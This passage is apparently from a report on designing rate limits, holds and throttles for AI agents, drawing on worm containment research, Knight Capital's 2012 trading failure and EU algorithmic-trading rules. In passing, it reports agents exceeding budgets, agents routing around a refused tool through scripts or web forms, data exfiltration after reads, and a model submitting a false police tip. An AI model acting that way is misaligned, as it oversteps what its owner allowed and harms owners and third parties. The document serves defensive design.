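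Holding emails in an outbox works only if a person or a program checks the outbox. If the owner learns of the problem from recipients' complaints, they can't begin to respond until the first email arrives, so the hold delays the damage without reducing it. An alarm should therefore monitor what the agent has asked to do.

Holding an agent's actions until the end of a task makes them easier to review, because a reviewer who sees 40 nearly identical emails together can spot a mistake that looks harmless in any one of them. *Cordon* (2026) compares the points at which a system can check an agent's actions and notes that later checks can examine more of what the agent did but may come too late to prevent irreversible effects. Its design holds those effects back until it has checked the whole task.

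A delay between actions gives weaker protection than a holding period. In the workflows described above, GitHub enforces a ten-second gap between assignments to agents, and nobody can turn this gap off. Five assignments take about 40 seconds, but the first takes effect immediately.

Some actions can be undone after they take effect. Before acting, *CoAgent*'s tools save whatever they would need to undo the action. The system marks outside email and payments as irreversible and blocks them until agents earlier in its ordering have finished. *NaSh* (2025), a design for a command line that uses a language model, suggests that services report a deadline for undoing each call. When one call triggers several others, the earliest deadline applies to all of them. If a customer can cancel an order for an hour but can stop its confirmation email for only 30 seconds, the deadline for undoing the whole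 purchase is 30 seconds.

Undoing an action can also do damage. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested ways to reverse an agent's edit to a file after someone else had changed the same file. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original text but erased the other person's work. Merging the versions kept changes to separate paragraphs and left overlapping changes for a person to resolve.

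### Keeping a strict limit usable

If a single limit of 15 actions in ten minutes covers everything an agent does, the agent can hardly do any work, because answering one customer may take dozens of searches. This is much less of a problem when reads use little of the limit and only irreversible actions use a lot.

Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes, from reads to effects that nobody can undo. They count a change as fully reversible only if the earlier state is on record, the agent's account can restore it without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. They put delivering a message to an outsider in the most severe class, even if the sender can later delete it.

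They labelled 536 tools and placed 62% in the class for reads and 21% in the most severe class. The labels are drafts, and the exact shares are uncertain. When one of the researchers reviewed 148 of the labels with help from an AI, only 75 of the new ratings matched the originals, and most of the rest were more severe.

Records of what agents do also suggest that most calls are reads. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to 1,209 harmless benchmark runs containing 8,761 agent calls. The rules would have required approval for 1,904 of those calls, or about 22%. Mohammadi also found external effects in 22% of calls in a larger collection of runs from related benchmarks. A strict limit on those effects would leave nearly four-fifths of the calls unaffected.

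Weighting actions differently also lets more work through for the same risk. In Mohammadi's simulation, agents did 1.8 times as much business when the limit counted payments according to how much of each was recoverable, rather than at face value. Half the normal budget still let through 93% of routine purchases.

The limit also restricts legitimate bursts. With the full budget, only 14% of the purchases prompted by the price alert went through, and later routine purchases had to wait for the budget to refill. Letting a person approve up to 50 extra purchases per period restored 93% of those later purchases and added $75,000 of exposure. A company whose agents must act together in an emergency will need someone available to approve the extra spending.

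Low-severity reads carry some risk too. An agent that reads confidential documents can put their contents into its next email, or into the address of a web page it requests. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that, once an agent has read data, puts any call that could send data out in the most severe class, unless the destination is on an approved list. They replayed recorded attacks, 29 of which they could trace to a particular action. The rule caught all 29, while a rule that only distinguished reads from writes caught 18, and it added only nine approval requests across the 1,209 harmless runs. All 11 extra catches came from treating web requests as possible leaks, so the result may not carry over to other kinds of attack.

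### A design for an email agent

Consider an agent that answers a small company's mail. On a busy day it sends about 30 replies. During working hours the owner can respond to an alarm within ten minutes, but nobody watches the mailbox for 12 hours overnight. The limiter could charge for the agent's operations as follows:

| Operation | Charge or rule |
|---|---|
| Read or search mail | No sending credits; a separate limit of 200 messages an hour |
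| Save a draft or add a label | Free |
| Move a message to the bin | No sending credits; a separate limit of 50 a day |
| Reply to people already in the conversation | 1 credit per recipient |
| Write to a new address | 5 credits per recipient |
| Forward a message, attach a file or write to a mailing list | A person approves each one |
| Delete permanently | Blocked |

The sending bucket holds 5 credits and regains one a minute. Each new address uses 5 credits, so the agent can write to one immediately and to three within ten minutes. Copied recipients count, so adding 50 new people to a reply would require 250 credits, more than the bucket can hold.

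A second allowance of 40 credits doesn't refill automatically. The owner reads a list of recipients and subject lines, then resets the balance to 40. Unused credits don't carry over, so the agent can never use more than 40 between checks. Every email also waits in an outbox for 15 minutes.

The next table adds these protections one at a time and shows the maximum number of people who could receive an unwanted reply. In the first row the limiter counts messages, each of which can go to 100 people, and in the other rows it counts recipients. The last two rows assume that the owner doesn't renew the allowance.

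| Limit | Stopped after 10 minutes | Unnoticed for 12 hours | Unnoticed for 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 messages, one back every second | 66,000 | 4,326,000 | 518,406,000 |
| 60 recipients, one back every second | 660 | 43,260 | 5,184,060 |
| 5 recipients, one back every minute | 15 | 725 | 86,405 |
| The same, with a total of 40 | 15 | 40 | 40 |
| The same, with a 15-minute hold | 0 | 40 | 40 |

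The limits leave room for normal work. If all 30 replies are ready at once, the first five enter the outbox immediately and the rest follow over 25 minutes. The hold delays each reply by 15 minutes, which customers will rarely notice in email but would notice in a live chat. A newsletter to 500 customers would exceed the limits, so the owner should send it separately, with fixed text and a fixed recipient list.

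An alarm set to go off at ten messages in the outbox would sound five minutes into a runaway burst of replies, leaving the owner ten minutes to empty the outbox before the first message left. The alarm might also sound on a busy morning, when the owner could dismiss it after a glance at the outbox.

The limit relies on the owner reading the list before each renewal, a check meant to catch the problem on the first day. An owner who renews the 40 credits every day without reading it allows 2,400 unwanted emails in 60 days, which is still far fewer than 86,405.

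The limiter should count emails by mailbox, so that helper agents share the allowance, and it should check the bucket and the total in one indivisible step. It should refuse excess emails instead of storing them, and refuse every email if it cannot reach its database. The email provider's own quota can serve as a backstop if the limiter has a bug. Amazon's email service has a separate quota for each AWS Region, so the agent's credentials should work in only one.

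Even so, one credit is enough to send a very harmful email. A single reply could contain a customer's medical details or accept a contract on the company's behalf, and a smaller bucket won't make that reply less damaging. To keep h low, the company has to restrict what the agent can read while it answers each message and require approval for replies that make commitments.

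## Have throttles limited the damage done by fast automated systems?

Throttles, which slow or stop a program that acts too fast, have halted computer worms in laboratory tests. A working limit would probably also have saved the trading firm Knight Capital most of the $460 million it lost in 45 minutes in 2012. But a throttle on half the machines in a network barely slowed a worm, and a slow enough worm can avoid the throttle. There is much less evidence about AI agents, and some of the harm they do takes only one action.

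### How the virus throttle works

A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine with little or no human help. An infected machine scans for others with a security flaw, breaks into them and sends each a copy that also starts scanning. Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi (2005), in *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, report that the Code Red worm infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours in July 2001. The Slammer worm of 2003 infected an estimated 75,000 in 30 minutes.

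Williamson argued in *Throttling Viruses* (2002) that worms spread too fast for people to respond, so the defence had to be automatic. An infected machine contacts as many different machines as it can, while a healthy one makes fewer connections, often to machines it has contacted recently. Williamson therefore proposed limiting only connections to new machines.

Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, describe a version built at Hewlett-Packard's laboratories. It keeps a list of up to five recently contacted machines and applies these rules:

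1. If the destination is on the list, let the connection through.
2. If it isn't, but the list has a free place, add the destination and let the connection through.
3. Otherwise, put the attempt in a queue.
4. Once a second, release the attempt at the head of the queue, along with any others to the same destination. That destination replaces the oldest one on the list.
5. If the queue is empty and the list is full, remove the oldest destination, which makes room for one new connection.
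6. If the queue reaches 100 attempts, block all further connections.

The first five rules work much like a token bucket that holds one credit, regains it after a second and delays any excess contacts. A machine that has been running for a while can immediately contact one new machine, and only a machine with an empty list can immediately contact five.

The sixth rule uses the queue as an alarm. In normal use the queue rarely held more than a handful of attempts, so a long queue was strong evidence of a worm. The throttle delays connections on weak evidence, because a legitimate program loses only a second or so, but it shuts the machine off only when the evidence is strong.

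### How quickly it stopped a worm

Twycross and Williamson infected a machine with the Nimda worm and with a test worm whose speed they could set. They also tested a version of the throttle against Slammer. The table shows some of their results.

| Worm | Attempts per second | Time until blocked | Connections let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test worm | 20 | 5.44 seconds | 5 |
| Test worm | 40 | 2.34 seconds | 2 |
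| Test worm | 100 | 0.91 seconds | 1 |
| Nimda | 120 | 0.25 seconds | 1 |
| Test worm | 200 | 0.02 seconds | 0 |
| Slammer | 850 | 0.02 seconds | 0 |

If a worm tries s new machines a second, the queue grows by about s − 1 attempts a second and fills after

100/(s − 1) seconds.

At 20 attempts a second the formula gives 5.3 seconds, close to the measured time. The fastest worms filled the queue sooner than the formula predicts, probably because they sent their attempts in bursts.

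The formula also shows that a slower worm gets more connections through. At two attempts a second, the queue fills in 100 seconds, and about 100 connections leave in that time. At one attempt a second, the queue never fills, so the worm can contact 3,600 machines an hour for as long as it runs.

The throttle seems to have caused little trouble for normal users. Researchers who ran it on their own machines reported no problems. Twycross and Williamson also recorded traffic on Hewlett-Packard's internal network and ran it through a simulated throttle. Most traffic passed without delay, and the throttle flagged no legitimate traffic as a worm. These results were preliminary and came from the company that designed the throttle. The paper doesn't give the percentage of connections delayed.

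Other signals can separate worms from normal traffic more accurately. *Empirical Analysis of Rate Limiting Mechanisms* (Wong, Bielski and colleagues, 2005) compared several schemes using real traffic and attacks recorded on a large network. Limits based on DNS, the internet's directory of names and addresses, made substantially fewer errors than limits based on other traffic statistics. Ordinary programs usually look up a name before they connect, whereas a scanning worm generates numerical addresses itself. The earlier email design similarly distinguishes replies from messages to strangers.

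A throttle can also limit damage while a slower but more accurate check runs. *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections* (Schechter, Jung and Berger, 2004) combines a connection limit with a statistical test that identifies scanning machines.

### When only some machines have a throttle

Twycross and Williamson then released Nimda on an isolated network of 16 machines and varied how many of them had the throttle. They repeated each experiment ten times.

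| Machines with the throttle | Spread of Nimda | Worm traffic compared with no throttles |
|---|---|---|
| None | All 16 infected in just over 20 minutes | 100% |
| 25% | Little change | About 75% |
| 50% | Little change | Less than half |
| 75% | About half infected in 20 minutes, and not all after 70 | About 10% |
| All | No spread | Falls quickly to zero |

Throttling only some of the machines reduced traffic much more than it reduced infections, because the throttle restricts what leaves a machine but doesn't protect that machine from attack. When eight of the 16 machines were throttled, the other eight could still scan at full speed and infect all 16. Each throttled machine stopped adding to the traffic, which matters because Nimda's connection requests had caused routers and firewalls to fail.

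In models and simulations of larger networks, throttles on individual machines slow a worm only in proportion to the number of machines that have them. Limits on backbone routers, which carry traffic from many machines, work about as well as a throttle on every machine behind them. The mail service is the equivalent of a backbone router for an email agent, because it can limit every agent that uses the mailbox.

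### Slow worms and long windows

A worm can stay below a limit of one new machine a second by trying one every two seconds. In *A Multi-Resolution Approach for Worm Detection and Containment*, Sekar, Xie and colleagues studied a week of traffic from a university department with 1,133 machines to find a way to catch such worms without disrupting normal users. Normal machines sometimes contacted many others within seconds, but they rarely kept this up for minutes. A limit can therefore allow a high rate over a short window but only a much lower average rate over a long one.

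Sekar and colleagues first used this pattern to detect worms. For windows from 10 to 500 seconds, they set thresholds low enough to catch a worm that tries one new machine every ten seconds. On a later day's traffic from the same department, these thresholds raised about 14 alarms an hour, compared with more than 1,200 for a single 20-second window set to catch the same worms.

Sekar and colleagues then simulated a worm that tried one address every two seconds among 100,000 machines, 5,000 of them vulnerable. Once the detector flagged a machine, the limiter restricted its new connections, and an administrator took it off the network one to eight minutes later. They set the single-window and multi-window limits so that each would disrupt about 0.5% of normal activity.

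| Response after detection | Vulnerable machines infected after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|
| Disconnection only | About 3,000 |
| Single 20-second limit, then disconnection | About 1,500 |
| Limits over several windows, then disconnection | About 500 |

Limits over several windows without disconnection worked about as well as a single limit with disconnection. For a slow worm, the choice of windows mattered as much as an administrator's intervention.

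Sellke and colleagues proposed limiting the total number of scans instead of the rate. Suppose V machines are vulnerable, out of 2³² possible internet addresses. A scan of a random address finds one of them with probability

p = V/2³².

If each infected machine can make at most M scans, it infects at most Mp others on average. The worm is certain to die out if this average is no more than one, so the condition is

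M ≤ 1/p.

Code Red had about 360,000 vulnerable machines to attack, which gives a limit of 11,930 scans per machine. Slammer had 120,000, which gives a limit of 35,791. The limit doesn't depend on how fast the machines scan.

With a limit of 10,000 scans, a machine infected with Code Red would infect about 0.84 others on average, so each machine infected at the start would lead to an outbreak of about six machines. Sellke and colleagues calculate a 99% chance that the worm would infect fewer than 360 machines in all, or 0.1% of those vulnerable.

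A limit of one new machine a second allows 11,930 scans in 3.3 hours. In a day, a machine infected with a slow version of Code Red could make 86,400 scans and find about seven vulnerable machines. The worm would spread more slowly but wouldn't die out.

Sellke and colleagues would cap the total over weeks or months. Based on traffic from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, they expect the cap to interfere little with normal use. Their calculation assumes that the worm picks addresses at random and that every infected machine obeys the limit. An infected machine that received a new allowance each month could keep the worm spreading, so someone has to check machines before renewing their allowances.

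### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, software at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, flooded the stock market with unintended orders. The SEC, the US markets regulator, explains how it happened in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. The servers still had a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. This function originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting code to another part of the program and didn't test whether the old function still worked.

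In late July 2012, a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on the old function. When the new type of order reached the eighth server on 1 August, the old function started sending orders with no check on when to stop.

Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. That is roughly 1,500 trades a second, or 19,000 for each customer order. Knight ended up holding $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in some companies and owing $3.15 billion of shares in others. It lost over $460 million, an average of about $10 million a minute.

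Before the market opened at 9:30 a.m., an internal system at Knight sent employees 97 emails about an error in the router. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, senior employees saw a large position building in one account. But Knight's monitoring tool didn't display the account's limit or send automatic alerts, and its reports became inaccurate when trading was heavy.

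Knight's staff also made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked correctly while the router was still trading. Those servers then started running the faulty old function too. The SEC found that Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

### Which limit would have cut Knight's loss

The router normally handled at least 1% of all trading in listed US shares, so Knight would have needed a high limit on orders per second. Even a cap of 150 trades a second, a tenth of the rate that morning, would have allowed 405,000 trades in 45 minutes.

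A working limit on unwanted positions would have stopped the router much sooner. The account where the trades accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to the software that sent orders. The positions grew to $6.65 billion, or about $2.5 million a second on average. At that pace, they would have reached the limit within a second.

The next table compares possible limits, assuming that trades, positions and losses all grew at a steady rate. Under that assumption, each trade cost Knight about $115.

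| Limit | Trades allowed | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| No working limit, as happened | 4 million | $460 million |
| 150 trades a second for 45 minutes | 405,000 | $47 million |
| 1,000 trades for each customer order | 212,000 | $24 million |
| $2 million of unwanted positions | 1,200 | $140,000 |
| 1,000 trades for the whole router | 1,000 | $115,000 |

These figures are rough because the loss didn't grow evenly. Knight's own trades moved prices. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the trading while the price moved by more than 10%. A smaller burst would probably have moved prices less and cost less per trade.

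The last row has the lowest loss, but its limit would be useless in practice because normal business would use up 1,000 trades very quickly. A better limit would depend on what the customer ordered. If a customer asks for 500 shares, the router should stop after buying 500. The old function made this check until Knight moved the counting code, and the SEC suggests a similar control that compares the orders leaving the router with those entering it.

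Any such limit also has to count orders that are still awaiting a result. The SEC criticised some of Knight's position limits for ignoring outstanding orders. At 1,500 trades a second, a half-second delay in counting lets through another 750 trades.

A US rule adopted in 2010 already required brokers, including Knight, to automatically block orders that would exceed preset financial thresholds and orders that appeared to be duplicates. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they met the rule, but the staff hadn't considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

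Knight had also had a warning. In October 2011, one of its trading desks used data from a weekend test to set live prices, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system to stop offering prices after a single trade but, according to the SEC, didn't consider whether its other systems needed controls against erroneous orders.

### A throttle that a person must reset

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), the technical standard on algorithmic trading known as RTS 6, requires a limit of the kind Knight lacked. A trading firm must count how many times an automated strategy has run. After a preset number of repeated executions, the system must switch itself off and stay off until a designated employee turns it back on.

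The throttle therefore sets a total that only a person can renew, like the 40-credit allowance in the earlier email design. The strategy stops even if nobody has noticed the fault, and the employee can look for the cause before restarting it. If the employee restarts the strategy without finding the fault, it gets another full allowance.

Firms must also limit the number of messages they send to an exchange and the size and value of each order. They must count every order toward these limits as soon as they send it, which closes the gap that the SEC found in Knight's position limits. Another rule requires firms to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately, as an email agent's owner would by deleting all its unsent messages.

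The standard also requires alerts within five seconds of a relevant event. On average, Knight made about 7,400 trades and lost $850,000 every five seconds, and someone would still have had to read the alert and respond. Monitoring helps with slower faults, but a system as fast as Knight's also needs an automatic stop.

A firm can override its controls to send a blocked order only temporarily, for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. Risk managers have to check the order and a designated person has to authorise it. This avoids the problem with spending caps that stay off for the rest of the month once someone lifts them.

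The standard leaves the numbers to each firm and doesn't name an algorithm such as a token bucket. It does specify that the throttle applies to a trading strategy, and that controls on exposure can apply to a client, a financial instrument, a trader, a trading desk or the whole firm.

National regulators have enforced these requirements differently. ESMA (2026), the EU's financial markets regulator, published guidance in February to make supervision more consistent, including for limits that apply before an order goes out. According to a summary by the law firm CMS, *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, firms must implement all the required controls, including the throttle, and automatically block orders that break a limit. ESMA also strongly recommends warnings to traders, but these can't replace the automatic blocks.

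These documents set out what trading firms must do, but they don't measure how much money throttles have saved. The evidence that a throttle would have helped Knight comes from calculations about one failure, not from a rerun of that morning with a throttle in place.

### How closely agents resemble worms and trading software

An email agent resembles Knight's router more than it does a worm, because its owner has authorised it to act and each action may look normal until the agent has repeated it hundreds of times. Agents do exceed their limits, as Khan's 63 confirmed budget overruns show. Knight's failure suggests tying an agent's limit to its task, since an agent with 30 messages to answer has no obvious reason to send 300 replies, even if its hourly allowance permits them.

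Agents that can start other agents resemble worms, so Sellke and colleagues' reasoning also applies to how many agents there will be. If each agent starts 0.84 others on average, the first leads to about six agents in total, including itself. If each starts 1.2 on average, the number may keep growing until something else stops it. A cap on the total number of agents would end this growth, but a limit on how fast they can start others would only delay it.

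A version of the virus throttle could also protect a mailbox. Suppose it releases one email a minute to people the agent hasn't written to before, and shuts the agent off when ten are waiting. A faulty agent that tries to send five a second fills the queue in about two seconds, after sending one or two emails. An agent that tries to send one a minute never fills the queue, so the owner still needs a limit on the total sent.

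Throttle settings would be harder to choose for agents than they were for worms. Healthy machines rarely contacted more than one new machine a second, while the worms in the tests tried to contact between 20 and 850 a second. An agent's normal work can come in bursts. If an agent has 30 replies ready at once and each goes to someone new, the mailbox throttle would shut it off. Exempting replies to people who wrote first would solve that problem, and the owner could use the agent's past activity to set the threshold for other messages, as Sekar and colleagues did with network traffic.

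Unlike Nimda and Knight's router, an agent can respond to a refusal by finding another route. If it can't send mail through one tool, it may use a script or a web form instead, which is a further reason to put the limit on the mailbox itself.

Advice for agent developers is less specific than the trading rules. OWASP recommends rate limits without specifying an algorithm, a key or a number. OpenAI advises limiting by user but leaves the number to the developer. GitHub, however, sets numbers for its agent workflows.

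The tests of agents described earlier don't settle how much harm a throttle prevents. The HiveMind tests measured completed work, and Mohammadi measured losses, but only with simulated agents. Neither compared the damage from a malfunctioning agent with and without a throttle, as Twycross and Williamson did with Nimda.

Such a test would still miss harm done by a single action. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The website marked the tip as spam. Detecting and reporting the incident took two months, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026).

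A limit of one submission a day would have allowed the tip, as would every throttle described above. Preventing it would have required blocking the agent's access to the website or having a person approve the submission. If the model had kept sending tips during those two months, a rate limit could only have reduced the number of further tips, and a limit of one a day would still have allowed about 60.
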